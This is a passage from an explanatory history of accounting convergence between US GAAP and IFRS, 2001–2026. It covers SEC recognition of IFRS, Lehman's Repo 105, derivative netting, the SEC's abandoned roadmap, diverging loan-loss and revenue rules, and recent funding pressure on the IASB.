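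The evidence on how well companies applied IFRS was mixed. SEC staff had reviewed the accounts of more than 100 foreign companies and said the problems they found were no more widespread or serious than those in accounts under US GAAP. But the CFA Institute pointed out that many of the auditors' opinions on those accounts confirmed compliance only with a national or European version of IFRS. The SEC responded by requiring an opinion on the IASB's version, and it relied on cooperation with foreign regulators to keep enforcement consistent. To address gaps in the standards, it continued to require the extra American disclosures from oil and gas companies.

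The savings were probably larger than the SEC estimated. About 140 of the roughly 1,100 foreign companies that filed with the SEC could benefit at first, and the SEC assumed that each would save 132 hours a year, three-quarters of them charged by outside professionals at $400 an hour. That comes to about $40,000 in fees per company, or $5.5 million in total. The few companies that commented on the estimate thought it was too low, and Financial Executives International said that a good reconciliation essentially required a second set of books.

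### Europe's side of the bargain

The SEC also had to consider American companies, many of which had shares or bonds listed in Europe and could use US GAAP there. The European Commission was discussing a rule that would make any company not using IFRS reconcile its accounts. According to the book chapter *Relations with the US*, the Commission and the SEC then agreed on a plan under which each side would drop or avoid such requirements. The SEC discussed with FASB and the IASB how much progress it wanted, and the two boards set the milestones in their 2006 memorandum.

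This gave each side a domestic lobby for opening its market to the other. European companies wanted the SEC to accept IFRS because reconciliation cost them money. American finance chiefs wanted this too because they feared a matching European requirement, which Financial Executives International called "inextricably linked" to the SEC's choice. The prospect of access also attracted other countries to IFRS. By the time the SEC adopted its rule, Canada and Israel had announced that they would move to IFRS. About 580 of the SEC's foreign filers came from those two countries.

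The EU completed the exchange in December 2008, when the Commission decided that US GAAP and Japan's accounting rules were equivalent to IFRS from the start of 2009. Companies from Canada, China, India and South Korea could use their national rules until the end of 2011, while their governments moved towards IFRS or brought national rules closer to IFRS. The EU counted rules as equivalent if investors could assess a company much as they would from IFRS accounts and would probably make the same decisions about its securities. The rules did not have to produce the same profit figure, so US GAAP could pass despite many differences from IFRS.

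The result worked like mutual recognition, but no treaty bound the two sides. Each had made its own decision, expecting the other to do the same. The terms were not quite equal. An American company could use US GAAP in Europe without qualification, but a European bank that used the hedging carve-out had to reconcile its accounts in the United States once the two-year exception ended, even if those accounts fully complied with EU law.

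### How the three methods compare

| | Adoption by law (EU) | Convergence by agreement (FASB and IASB) | Recognition (SEC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Two and a half years from the regulation to its general start date | Several small changes and one major topic in six years | Four months from proposal to decision, after a roadmap in 2005 |
| Depth | More than 7,000 listed companies changed their consolidated accounts | Both sides' companies changed, but only on the topics the boards agreed on | No accounting rule changed; about 140 companies could benefit at first |
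| Main cost | Every affected company had to convert its accounts | Years of work by two boards, and repeated changes for companies | Some investors lost information they used |
| Reversal | New EU legislation, and another conversion for companies | Either board could stop cooperating | A new SEC rule, and renewed reconciliation for companies |

The SEC could recognize foreign standards quickly only because the EU had already done the harder work of moving its member states to a common set. If each of the EU's 27 members in 2007 had kept its own accounting rules, the SEC would have had to assess up to 27 sets, and American investors would have had to learn them. The SEC had tried recognition with Canada in 1991 and had still required a reconciliation for shares. By 2007 it had one widely used set of foreign standards to judge, and the board that wrote them was working with FASB to improve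 them.

Only convergence changed the rules for American companies. That is a strong argument for the slowest method, provided that the boards keep at it.

The EU's law is the hardest to reverse as a whole, but the IAS 39 episode showed that the Commission could depart from it one passage at a time. The SEC's rule has lasted. A 2024 staff statement describes it as current law, though in 2025 the agency's chairman raised the possibility of reconsidering it, as Linklaters' *SEC Could Reconsider Whether Non-U.S. IFRS Issuers Must Reconcile ...* reports. Bringing back the reconciliation would require a formal rule change and impose a visible cost on foreign companies, giving them reason to object. FASB and the IASB had promised only their best efforts, so either board could stop without repealing anything.

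## How companies used differences between accounting rules, 2001–2010

While FASB and the IASB negotiated, companies still worked under rules that differed from country to country. Lehman Brothers, a New York investment bank, engaged in regulatory arbitrage by using an English legal opinion to take up to $50 billion of securities off its balance sheet at the end of a quarter. US GAAP and IFRS also treated derivatives so differently that a bank's total assets could be 50% larger under one than under the other, although the banks had done nothing to cause this.

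Both differences affected leverage, which is a company's assets divided by its equity. A bank with assets of 2,000 and equity of 100 has leverage of 20, and a 5% fall in the value of its assets would wipe out its equity. Lenders, rating agencies and regulators watch leverage, so a bank gains if its assets look smaller.

### Lehman's Repo 105

Investment banks borrow heavily through repurchase agreements, or repos. The bank hands over securities for cash and agrees to buy them back, often within days, for the same sum plus interest. The contract is written as a sale but works as a loan, with the securities as collateral. Banks normally record it as a loan, keeping the securities on their balance sheets and listing the cash they must repay as a debt.

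From about 2001, Lehman recorded some of its repos as sales. It went bankrupt in September 2008, and Valukas (2010), the examiner who investigated the collapse, explained the method in *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner*. In an ordinary repo, lenders typically wanted securities worth about 2% more than the cash. In these deals, Lehman handed over at least $105 of bonds, or $108 of shares, for every $100 it received. Its staff called the bond deals "Repo 105". The lenders did not usually ask for the extra collateral.

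Lehman offered $105 of securities for every $100 of cash because of a FASB standard, SFAS 140, which let a company record a sale only if it had given up control of the securities. FASB reasoned that a company keeps control if it holds enough cash to buy nearly identical securities should the other side fail to return them, and it considered cash worth 98% of the securities clearly enough. Lehman held only about 95%, so Lehman concluded that it had given up control and could record billions of dollars of these transactions as sales.

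Suppose a bank has securities of 2,100, debts of 2,000 and equity of 100, so its leverage is 21. It hands over securities of 105 for cash of 100 and records a sale. Its assets still total 2,100, made up of securities of 1,995, cash of 100, and a contract worth 5, because it may buy back securities worth 105 for 100. It then uses the cash to pay off other debts of 100, which leaves assets of 2,000, recorded debts of 1,900 and leverage of 20. In reality it still owes 2,000, because it must pay 100 to get its securities back. If it had recorded a loan instead, its leverage would still be 21.

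Lehman did this on a large scale just before the end of each quarter, when it had to publish its balance sheet. After seven to ten days, it borrowed money elsewhere and bought the securities back.

### Why the opinion came from London

The extra collateral was not enough on its own, because SFAS 140 also required the securities to be out of reach of the seller's creditors, even if the seller went bankrupt. That is mostly a question of law, so auditors generally wanted a lawyer's opinion that the deal was a "true sale". Lehman could not find an American law firm that would give one. The US Supreme Court had held in 1994 that repos were loans for tax purposes. Tax treatment is a separate question, but the ruling may help explain why American lawyers were unwilling.

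The London law firm Linklaters gave an opinion under English law on repos that used a standard international contract. It addressed the opinion to Lehman's London subsidiary for the subsidiary's sole benefit, though Lehman could show a copy to its auditors. The opinion did not mention US GAAP or SFAS 140. According to the ABA Journal's *Lehman Used Linklaters Opinion to Justify Aggressive Accounting, Report Says*, nobody suggested that Linklaters had acted contrary to UK law.

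Lehman's American units also sent securities to London to get them off the balance sheet. An American unit transferred bonds worth $105 to the London subsidiary in an internal repo and received $105 in cash. The London subsidiary passed the bonds to an outside lender for $100, and the parent company supplied the other $5. When the deal ended, the bonds went back the same way. The parent combined all its subsidiaries in its US accounts, so a sale in London reduced the whole group's balance sheet.

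Valukas asked Lehman's former financial controller whether it had been a concern that American units were using London in this way when no American opinion was available. The controller said it had not, "because I never linked the issues in my head".

| End of quarter | Securities removed | Of which from American units | Reported net leverage | Net leverage without Repo 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
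| November 2007 | $38.6 billion | $8.3 billion | 16.1 | 17.8 |
| February 2008 | $49.1 billion | $14.9 billion | 15.4 | 17.3 |
| May 2008 | $50.4 billion | $13.6 billion | 12.1 | 13.9 |

Net leverage was Lehman's own measure, which left out certain low-risk and intangible assets. Lehman's auditor, Ernst & Young, had noted that a change of 0.1 in this ratio would usually be material, and Repo 105 lowered it by 1.7 to 1.9. Repo 105 improved the reported level more than the trend, since leverage fell by about four points over those six months with or without it. The level mattered because investors had been pressing investment banks to cut their leverage since mid-2007. Lehman could not sell many of its property loans without large losses, so it used liquid bonds in Repo 105 instead, although these deals cost more than ordinary repos. In both 2008 quarters it exceeded its internal limit on Repo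 105 by about $25 billion.

Between a fifth and a third of the securities came from Lehman's American units. Lehman did not have to move the rest across the Atlantic, but it needed the English legal opinion for those deals too, because they also reduced the assets in its American accounts.

Outsiders could not have worked this out from the published accounts, which stated that Lehman treated repos as borrowing. Its directors, the rating agencies and its regulators told the examiner, Valukas, they had not known. He did not decide whether the deals met SFAS 140, because the accounts could be misleading either way. He found enough evidence to support claims against several executives for the misleading reports and against Ernst & Young for negligence.

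Lehman's Repo 105 used a difference between English and American law, not one between US GAAP and IFRS. Lehman reported under US GAAP throughout. Two countries with identical accounting standards could have the same problem if the standards left a key question to local law.

But the effect of a common standard would have depended on which rule the two boards chose. Deutsche Bank's *SEC Form 20 F for 2007* (2008) explains that under US GAAP the treatment of a repo depended mainly on control, with a special test for the amount of collateral, while under IFRS it depended first on who bore the risks and rewards of the securities. Lehman still received the interest on its bonds and had to buy them back at a set price, so it kept nearly all the gains and losses. Under IFRS the bonds would probably have stayed on its balance sheet. Converging on the IFRS test would probably have stopped companies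 from removing bonds from their balance sheets this way, while a shared version of SFAS 140 would have allowed companies in many more countries to do so.

### Netting of derivatives

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. Two large banks may have thousands of these contracts with each other, some in favour of one bank and some in favour of the other. They usually sign a master netting agreement, under which all the contracts are settled with a single net payment if either bank defaults.

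Suppose bank A has some contracts with bank B that are worth 100 to A and others on which A owes 95. US GAAP allows A to report a single asset of 5. IFRS generally requires A to report assets of 100 and liabilities of 95, unless it has the right to offset the amounts at any time and intends to settle them together. A's equity is the same under both standards, but its total assets are 95 higher under IFRS.

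Corbi (2012) argues for the net figure in *Netting and Offsetting*, written on behalf of ISDA, the derivatives industry's trade association. If A went bankrupt, its other creditors could not claim the full 100 that B owes A, because B would first deduct the 95 that A owes B. The net figure of 5 is therefore useful to someone worried about bankruptcy, but the gross figures are more useful to someone who wants to know how much business A does in derivatives, or what would happen if a court refused to enforce the agreement.

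Deutsche Bank published its totals under both sets of rules when it moved from US GAAP to IFRS. Its *Interim Report 1Q2007* (2007) gives total assets on 31 March 2006 as €1,035 billion under US GAAP and €1,542 billion under IFRS. Equity was almost the same, at €30.8 billion and €30.0 billion, so assets were 34 times equity under US GAAP and 51 times under IFRS. The bank attributed €469 billion of the €508 billion gap in assets to "gross up", a category that includes repos, borrowed securities and other assets as well as derivatives.

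This example mainly shows a loss of comparability. The bank had the same contracts under both sets of rules, and it had not moved or redesigned any of them to get a better figure. It switched to IFRS, which made it look larger, because EU law required it to do so by 2007.

Investors could still misjudge the relative size of banks that reported under different rules. Corbi reports that at the end of 2009 Deutsche Bank had assets of $2,146 billion under IFRS and JP Morgan had $2,032 billion under US GAAP, so JP Morgan looked slightly smaller. Without netting of derivatives, JP Morgan would have reported another $1,485 billion, making it more than 60% larger than Deutsche Bank. Analysts could make this correction because JP Morgan disclosed the amount it had netted, whereas Lehman disclosed no such figure for Repo 105.

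A bank could use the difference for arbitrage if a legal limit were based on reported total assets and the bank could influence which accounting rules applied. If a regulator had required equity of at least 2.5% of total assets, Deutsche Bank would have passed on its 2006 figures under US GAAP, with 3.0%, and failed under IFRS, with 1.9%. A bank in that position would have a reason to move its parent company to a country that accepted net figures or, if the limit applied to each subsidiary separately, to move its derivatives to a subsidiary there.

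Regulators planning an international limit on bank leverage after the financial crisis saw the danger. The Basel Committee, which sets global standards for banks, was willing to consider basing the limit on accounting figures because it expected the rules to converge. In January 2011, FASB and the IASB jointly proposed to allow less netting than either set of rules did. The US Federal Reserve objected that this would make accounts less informative, and by June each board had decided to keep its own approach. Compliance Week reported that they settled instead for common disclosures to help investors understand the difference. The Bank of England adjusted banks' assets for the difference, as far as it could, before comparing their leverage.

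### Should rule books compete?

Some scholars have argued for letting companies choose their rule book, even though companies can exploit differences between rules. Sunder, in *Standards for Corporate Financial Reporting*, observes that most countries give one set of standards a local monopoly over listed companies. Dye and Sunder (2001), in *Why Not Allow the FASB and IASB Standards to Compete in the U.S.?*, examined what would happen if each American company could use either board's standards.

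The main fear is a race to the bottom. Suppose a company must report a loss of 10 million now under one set of rules but can wait under another. Managers of struggling companies switch to the second set. The board that sets the first loses users and influence, so it relaxes its rule, and the second board may then relax its own further to stay ahead. Dye and Sunder list other objections that make this more plausible. Most people who use accounts cannot follow the technical issues, so they might not notice a weaker rule, and the IASB might dilute its standards to win acceptance worldwide.

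The argument for competition assumes that investors will pay less for a company's shares if they know its chosen rule book lets it delay reporting losses. A healthy company then has a reason to choose the stricter rules, and investors can treat that choice as a sign of its health. The board with the lenient rules must improve them or be left with the weakest companies. Dye and Sunder also suggest that competition would protect standard-setters from interest groups, presumably because an industry gains less from influencing one board's rules if companies and investors can use the other's.

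A set of accounting standards becomes more useful as more companies adopt it, because analysts and auditors have to learn only one set. Opponents of competition between standards expect it to reduce this benefit, while its supporters disagree.

The idea had some political support. John Berlau of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, told Compliance Week that the United States should abandon convergence and let the two sets of standards compete under mutual recognition. FASB preferred convergence. Chief Executive's *In Search of a New Financial Order*, an article written from inside the board, warned that many informed observers thought a free choice would only add confusion and cost. FASB had an interest in opposing a proposal that would end its monopoly, but the cost is real, because American investors would have had to make the correction between JP Morgan and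 Deutsche Bank for pairs of American banks too.

Lehman's conduct is weak evidence for a race to the bottom. Lehman did not switch rule books, and there is no sign that FASB wrote the collateral test to attract companies from the IASB. Lehman's staff also believed by late 2007 that no rival investment bank still used such deals, although the examiner did not check this. If they were right, the lenient treatment had not spread through the industry. But the case exposes a weakness in the argument for competition, because investors can punish only conduct they know about. They would know which rule book a company had chosen, since the accounts and the auditor's opinion name it, but they had no way to know about Repo 105.

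The netting dispute is also a poor test, because the banks did not choose their rules and neither board adopted the other's position. In October 2008 the IASB loosened a rule to give European banks an option that American banks already had, but it did so because of pressure from politicians, not because companies were leaving.

A real test would need similar companies in one market that were free to choose their accounting rules. If competition weakens standards, as feared, companies with more to hide would choose the lenient rules without paying more for capital, and the boards would relax their standards as they lost users. If Dye and Sunder's case for competition is right, those companies would pay more for capital, stronger ones would choose the strict rules, and the boards would tighten their standards. Researchers would also need a way to tell a lenient rule from one that is just different,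 such as checking whether profits reported under it later turned out to be false.

The SEC created part of such a test in 2007, when it let foreign companies file accounts under either IFRS or US GAAP without reconciling IFRS figures to US GAAP. But EU companies had to use IFRS at home, so choosing US GAAP would have meant keeping a second set of accounts. Ending the reconciliation also removed information that investors would have needed to compare accounts under the two standards.

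## Why accounting convergence stopped, 2008–2026

At the start of 2008, a single set of accounting rules for the world's large markets looked achievable, and the SEC was considering IFRS for American companies. By 2012, the SEC had missed its own deadline for deciding, and the two standard-setting boards, the FASB and the IASB, had split over how banks should account for bad loans. The boards still published nearly identical revenue standards in 2014, so convergence ended gradually.

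### One week in October 2008

Under IAS 39, a bank had to value the securities it held for trading at market price and count every fall as a loss. In the autumn of 2008 those prices were collapsing. In rare circumstances, US GAAP let a bank move such securities to a category in which it did not have to value them at daily prices. IFRS did not allow this, and European leaders complained that the difference put their banks at a disadvantage.

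On 7 October the EU's finance ministers said they expected a solution by the end of the month and welcomed the European Commission's readiness to propose "appropriate measures", according to the statement in Mondo Visione's *Accounting Standards* (2008). The IASB could guess that these might include another carve-out like the one in 2004. Its trustees let it suspend the normal consultation, and it issued the change on 13 October. The board had finished the work in about a week without publishing a draft, according to a KPMG update in The Philippine Star (2008). The EU's technical advisers approved the change on 14 October, and its member states voted for it on 15 October.

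David Tweedie, the IASB's chairman, told the board that the immediate issue was political, according to the meeting notes in IAS Plus' *Reclassification of Financial Instruments Under IAS 39*. The board voted 11 to 2 to skip consultation. One member objected to both the content and the procedure.

The change was meant to put European and American banks on an equal footing, but it probably did not. One board member pointed out that American banks rarely moved securities in this way, because US GAAP's rules on writing down the moved assets discouraged it. The board adopted the American permission without those write-down rules, because they were too different from its own to reconcile in a few days and some members thought they were worse.

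It also backdated the change to 1 July. Suppose a bond was worth 95 on that date and 80 at the end of September. In October, a bank that already knew the price had fallen could reclassify the bond as of 1 July, keep it at 95 and avoid a loss of 15. Of 219 European banks reporting under IFRS, about a third used the change extensively in their 2008 accounts and avoided substantial losses.

Two weeks later the Commission asked for three more changes in time for the year-end accounts, according to IAS Plus' *EC asks IASB to amend IAS 39* (2008). One would have extended the relief to assets that banks had chosen to record at fair value, which the board had already refused. This time an IASB member told a public meeting that the board would make no more changes without full consultation, the trade magazine The Accountant reported. The dispute then moved to IFRS 9, the IASB's replacement for IAS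 39. The Accountant quoted the head of the EU's accounting advisory group as saying that if Europe rejected the first part of it, people could ask "is Europe still using IFRS?" The EU did not endorse IFRS 9 until November 2016.

October 2008 set an uncomfortable precedent for Americans deciding whether to give up their own rules, because a large user of IFRS had got a rule changed in a week. FASB also yielded to pressure in spring 2009, when it eased its guidance on market values within weeks of a hostile congressional hearing. For Washington, the difference was that the pressure on FASB came from American politicians.

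### The SEC's roadmap and the decision it never made

The SEC's *Roadmap for the Potential Use of Financial Statements* (November 2008) listed seven milestones towards IFRS for American companies. Four were conditions to be met: better standards, an accountable and properly funded parent body for the IASB, a way to file IFRS accounts as computer-readable data, and enough people trained to use the standards. The other three covered the timetable and early use. The SEC would decide in 2011 whether to require IFRS from 2014. In the meantime, some of the largest companies in industries that mostly used IFRS could switch early.

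All the commissioners had voted for the proposal on 27 August 2008, less than three weeks before Lehman collapsed. For *Political Ideology Shapes Reporting Regulation* (2025), Becker, Daske and colleagues interviewed a former SEC chair, four former commissioners and nine senior staff, and found that the commissioners had disagreed along party lines despite the unanimous vote. Republican commissioners wanted to let companies choose between IFRS and US GAAP, and trusted investors to judge the choice. Democrats doubted that IFRS was strict enough and feared a switch that nobody could undo.

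The disagreement was over a detail about companies that switched early. Republicans wanted these companies to reconcile their accounts once, when they switched. Democrats preferred that they publish some US GAAP figures every year, which would let them return to US GAAP if the SEC later decided against IFRS, but would also remove much of the reason to switch. The SEC put both versions in the proposal, and the commissioners voted before the staff had finished the text.

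The financial crisis then took priority. Mary Schapiro, who became SEC chair in January 2009, had doubts about the cost of IFRS and the IASB's independence. In February 2010 the SEC restated its support for global standards, but it dropped the option of early use and moved the possible start to 2015 or 2016. A senior SEC accountant later proposed "condorsement", in which FASB would bring its existing standards closer to IFRS and endorse new international standards one by one. The SEC had still not made a decision by the end of 2011.

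In July 2012 the SEC's staff published their final report, which made no recommendation. They considered the IASB's standards high quality but described several obstacles, which Journal of Accountancy's *Still in flux* (2012) summarises. The IFRS Foundation (2012) published its staff's reply that October.

One obstacle was cost. About 10,000 companies filed accounts with the SEC, and most had employees who knew little or nothing about IFRS. Switching would also have raised some companies' tax bills unless Congress or the tax authorities intervened. Suppose a shop buys one item for 10 and later an identical one for 14, then sells one for 20. US GAAP lets it assume that it sold the newer item, for a profit of 6. IFRS does not allow this method, so the profit might be 10. American tax law lets companies use the method for tax only if they also use it in their published accounts, so companies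 that switched to IFRS could no longer have used it for tax.

The foundation's staff answered with cost figures from countries that had already switched. In Canada, two-thirds of 146 companies had budgeted less than C$500,000 each for the switch. The foundation wanted the United States to adopt IFRS, so it had a reason to choose encouraging examples. But it conceded that the short-term benefits might be smaller for the United States, which already had standards with a solid reputation. That is a stronger argument against switching than the cost, because a country gains a lot from IFRS when foreign investors don't understand its existing rules, and they already knew US GAAP.

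The SEC's staff also worried about U.S. influence over the standards. The IASB has no specific mandate to consider any one market's needs, Compliance Week reported, so the staff thought the United States would still need FASB to endorse each standard. The staff also found that companies generally complied with IFRS but applied it differently across countries. The IFRS Foundation agreed, but replied that enforcement was up to regulators, including the SEC.

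Funding was perhaps the most awkward subject. The SEC's staff objected that seven large accounting firms, whose clients had to follow the standards, would supply about a quarter of the foundation's 2012 collections. The foundation replied that the United States was part of the problem. It expected to collect £1.3 million from the country that year, compared with about £4.3 million if the American share had been based on the size of its economy. Americans held 20–25% of the seats on the foundation's various bodies. The SEC's staff said the agency could not raise money for a private organisation and might need Congress's approval to pay directly. Only American authorities could therefore fully fix the weakness that the SEC's staff had raised.

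The SEC could have acted despite these obstacles. According to Becker and colleagues, the two Republican commissioners still wanted to let companies choose between US GAAP and IFRS, while Schapiro and one Democrat leaned towards endorsement through FASB. The other Democrat, Luis Aguilar, saw no urgent need to replace US GAAP, so no plan had three votes. The Republicans had a note added to the report saying that the SEC had made no policy decision, so that a later commission could still allow IFRS. Their interviews took place in 2019, and Schapiro and two commissioners declined to take part, so some of the motives are uncertain, but public statements from the time support the party split.

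Hans Hoogervorst, Tweedie's successor at the IASB, responded to the report by saying that "the era of convergence is coming to an end". The foundation's staff warned that without an American decision to adopt IFRS, "a new period of divergence" might follow. The warning proved correct, and divergence had already begun in the accounting for loan losses.

### Loan losses

Before the crisis, both sets of rules let a bank record a loss on a loan only when there was evidence of trouble, such as a missed payment. Many critics thought this made banks report losses too late. The boards agreed that banks should instead estimate future losses and set aside an allowance, which reduces profit when the bank creates it. They disagreed about how large the allowance should be on the day the bank makes the loan.

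The boards worked on a shared method until July 2012, when FASB changed course after objections from American companies and investors. The Journal of Accountancy reported that Hoogervorst called it "deeply embarrassing" that three years of work had produced no acceptable solution. The IASB completed its rule in 2014 as part of IFRS 9, and FASB completed its own in 2016.

Under IFRS 9, a bank normally starts by recording the losses it expects from defaults in the next 12 months. If the risk of default later rises significantly, the bank must record the losses it expects over the loan's whole life. Under the US rule, the bank records those expected lifetime losses from the first day.

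Suppose a bank lends 1,000. The borrower has a 1% chance of defaulting within a year and a 5% chance over the life of the loan, and the bank would lose 40% of the loan if the borrower defaulted. Ignoring discounting, the first allowance is 1,000 × 1% × 40% = 4 under IFRS 9, and 1,000 × 5% × 40% = 20 under the US rule. If a recession then raises the lifetime chance of default to 15%, both rules require an allowance of 1,000 × 15% × 40% = 60.

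| | IFRS 9 | US rule |
|---|---|---|
| Allowance when the bank makes the loan | 4 | 20 |
| Allowance after the risk rises | 60 | 60 |
| Extra charge against profit when the risk rises | 56 | 40 |

A bank that makes 10 billion of such loans in a year charges 40 million against its profit under IFRS 9 and 200 million under the US rule. A fast-growing American bank therefore looks less profitable than an identical European one, but the European bank's profit falls more in a recession.

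The case for the IASB's rule is that a bank already charges for expected defaults through the interest rate. If it lends on fair terms, it has not lost 20 on the first day, and recording that loss understates early profits and overstates later ones. The case for the US rule is that an allowance of 4 covers only a fifth of the losses the bank expects. IFRS 9 also relies on managers to judge when risk has risen "significantly", and they may be slow to admit it. The 12-month limit is a practical compromise, since nothing special happens to a loan after a year.

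Neither argument is clearly wrong. The boards' old working rule was to replace the weaker standard with the better one, but here they could not agree which was better. American investors, who remembered that banks' allowances had been too small in 2008, mostly preferred the larger figure.

### A common revenue standard, and how it drifted

Convergence on revenue recognition went much better. US GAAP had many separate rules for particular industries, while IFRS had general ones with little detail, and neither board thought its existing rules were worth defending. In May 2014 they issued new standards with almost the same text.

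Both standards have the same five steps. A company identifies the contract, lists the separate goods and services it has promised, works out the total price, divides that price among the promises, and records revenue as it fulfils each one. For example, a phone company charges 50 a month for 24 months, or 1,200 in total, for a handset and a service plan. Sold separately, the handset would cost 400 and the plan 1,000. Under either standard, the company assigns 400/1,400 of the price to the handset, so it records about 343 when the customer receives the handset and about 36 a month for the service.

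Even so, the two standards differed from the start, partly because they defined "probable" differently. Both let a company apply the five steps only if it is "probable" that the customer will pay. Under IFRS this means more likely than not, while under US GAAP it means likely, which accountants usually take as at least 75%. If a customer has a 60% chance of paying, a company that uses IFRS can apply the steps and one that uses US GAAP cannot. The boards knew about this difference and expected it to affect few contracts, since companies seldom sell to customers who may well not pay.

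Further differences came from amendments. In 2016 FASB let companies choose to treat delivery as part of the sale. Suppose a company sells goods for 100, including delivery worth 5. The goods become the customer's when they leave the warehouse on 30 December, and they arrive on 3 January. Under US GAAP, the company may record all 100 in December. Under IFRS, if the delivery counts as a separate service, the company records 95 in December and 5 in January. The IASB considered offering the same choice and decided against it.

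Nobody intended to end the common standard. FASB responded sensibly to American companies' complaints that accounting for delivery separately was costly and gave investors little information. But each board hears mainly from the companies that use its own standards, and each amends its own text, so a series of reasonable responses to local complaints is enough to make two identical standards diverge.

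The boards' lease standards, published in 2016, differed from the start, although both require a company to show most leases on its balance sheet. If a tenant pays 100 at the end of each year for three years and the interest rate is 10%, both standards give an opening debt of about 249. Under US GAAP, the tenant in an ordinary property lease then records an expense of 100 a year. IFRS treats the lease like a purchase with borrowed money, so the expense is about 108 in the first year, 100 in the second and 92 in the third. The total expense is the same, but under IFRS the tenant reports lower profit in the first year and higher profit in the third.

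The gap can still widen. On 5 June 2026 the IASB discussed its review of the lease standard with FASB. The IFRS Foundation's *IASB Update* (2026) reports that on 23 June the IASB tentatively decided to clarify how a tenant accounts for rent that the landlord forgives, alongside research into making the standard cheaper to apply. Any resulting changes will affect American tenants only if FASB takes up the same questions.

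### Convergence as a game

A simple two-player game helps to explain why the boards converged on some topics but not others. Suppose each board must choose between its own rule and the other's. Both prefer a common rule to separate ones, but each wants the common rule to be its own. The numbers below stand for how much each board likes each outcome.

| | FASB uses its own rule | FASB uses the IASB's rule |
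|---|---|---|
| **IASB uses its own rule** | IASB 1, FASB 1 | IASB 3, FASB 2 |
| **IASB uses FASB's rule** | IASB 2, FASB 3 | IASB 0, FASB 0 |

If the IASB is sure that FASB will not move, it does better by giving way (a payoff of 2) than by holding out (1), and the same is true for FASB. There are therefore two stable outcomes in which the boards share a rule, since neither board would gain by abandoning the shared rule on its own. Game theorists call this the "battle of the sexes", after a story about a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different events.

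The difficulty is choosing between the two outcomes. If each board expects the other to give way, both hold out and get 1. There is also an equilibrium in which each board chooses at random, holding out three-quarters of the time. At those odds, the other board gets 1.5 on average whether it holds out or gives way, so neither can do better by changing its odds. The boards then end up with a common rule only three times in eight, although both want one.

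This fits the early years after the Norwalk agreement of 2002 quite well. The boards had a long list of small differences, so each could concede some and win others. It also helps to explain the revenue standard, where both boards were replacing rules they disliked, so neither had to accept the other's.

To apply the game to loan losses, suppose a board that gives way also faces angry banks and investors at home, which reduces its payoff by 1.5. Giving way is then worth only 0.5, less than the 1 it gets from holding out, so separate rules become the only stable outcome. The boards may still sincerely want a common standard, but less than they want to avoid a fight at home.

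The SEC's indecision also weakened the incentives to converge. FASB had good reason to accept IFRS rules as long as the SEC might soon require American companies to use them anyway. After 2012 that reason largely disappeared. Foreign companies had no direct reason to lobby for convergence either, because they no longer had to prepare a reconciliation.

The game does not explain what happened in October 2008, because the pressure came from finance ministers, who were not players in it. It also does not explain why the SEC failed to decide, because the SEC was five commissioners who wanted different things. Finally, the game predicts that a common rule will last, but the boards' versions of the revenue standard drifted apart, probably because no board ever had to choose between keeping the common standard and abandoning it. Each amendment brought a visible benefit at home and reduced comparability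 only slightly.

### New pressure from Washington

For more than a decade after 2012, American companies used US GAAP, foreign companies could file under IFRS, and the SEC did not change this arrangement. On 10 September 2025 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, questioned the arrangement in a speech in Paris. He said that if the IASB did not receive "full, stable funding", the SEC might need to review its 2007 decision to stop requiring foreign companies to reconcile their IFRS accounts to US GAAP. Atkins had voted for that decision as a commissioner.

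His complaint was about the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), which the IFRS Foundation set up in 2021 to write standards for reporting on climate and similar risks. The foundation now had to find money for two boards. Ho's *SEC May Reconsider Foreign Companies' Use of Global Accounting Standards in US* gives the foundation's 2024 revenue as £67.6 million, 61% of it from contributions, which are largely voluntary. The foundation replied that the boards operate and are funded independently. The SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, said in December that most of the money given to the foundation goes to the ISSB. Both statements can be true, since donors can favor one board even if the two have separate budgets.

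Some American accountants want the reconciliation back whatever happens to the funding. Jack Ciesielski, an accounting analyst, told Ho that it used to provide first-rate evidence of how close the two sets of standards were in practice, which the boards could use to remove differences. The CFA Institute warned in 2007 about lost incentives to converge. Later events are consistent with that warning but do not prove it right, because the crisis and the SEC's indecision came at almost the same time.

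The threat is poorly suited to fixing the IASB's finances because the cost would fall on foreign companies, which do not control the foundation's budget, although they could press their governments to contribute more. The threat might also make the United States look like an unreliable partner to the countries whose money the IASB needs.

Hohl was friendlier towards convergence itself. At a conference in December 2025 he called for "as much cooperation and convergence as we can", according to Accounting Today's *SEC aims to renew global coordination of accounting, auditing standards*. If the IASB takes up a topic first, for example, FASB could use the comments the IASB has collected to finish its own standard sooner. The boards would share information but still write separate standards, which is much less than they promised at Norwalk. Another SEC official at the conference said such exchanges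 narrow the gap but do not always lead to identical results.

The foundation called the boards' joint meeting of 5 June 2026 an education meeting, and nobody asked the boards to decide anything. They discussed takeovers, leases, cash flow statements, financial instruments, cryptoassets and emerging issues.

In June 2025 the IFRS Foundation's trustees decided to cut both the IASB and the ISSB from 14 members to 10 by the end of 2028 (IFRS Foundation, 2025). That October the IASB's chair, Andreas Barckow, announced that he would leave after one term. Bloomberg Law's *Global Accounting Board Chair Barckow to Leave After First Term* (2025) noted the spending cuts but reported that the IASB would not say why he was leaving. The search for a successor overran, so the vice-chair, Linda Mezon-Hutter, took over temporarily when he left in June 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *Accounting Body Search for New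 Boss Slips Past Barckow’s Tenure* (2026) had reported she would.

The IFRS Foundation (2026) then chose Sam Woods, formerly the UK's chief banking supervisor, to chair the IASB from 1 October 2026. Steven Maijoor, a former head of the EU's markets regulator, will chair the trustees from January 2027. Hillary Salo will chair FASB from July 2027 (Cohn, 2026, *Hillary Salo named next FASB chair*). The foundation does not seem to be giving up its sustainability work to satisfy Atkins, since in August 2026 it was planning to strengthen both of its boards (Cohn, 2026, *IFRS Foundation plans overhaul*).

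By summer 2026 the SEC had given no public sign of beginning the review Atkins had raised. Most of its new proposals covered domestic companies, and the law firm Torys (2026) described comparable changes for foreign ones as still to be determined. But the SEC could restrict the use of IFRS without changing the 2007 rule. In 2025 it asked whether a company should need a minimum amount of trading outside the United States, or a listing on a major foreign exchange, to receive the concessions it gives foreign companies. Linklaters pointed out that those concessions include filing IFRS accounts without a reconciliation. Atkins said the SEC did not intend to discourage foreign listings, but a company that failed such a test could lose the right to file under IFRS alone, even if the IASB was well funded.

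## What common accounting rules achieved: the studies since 2003

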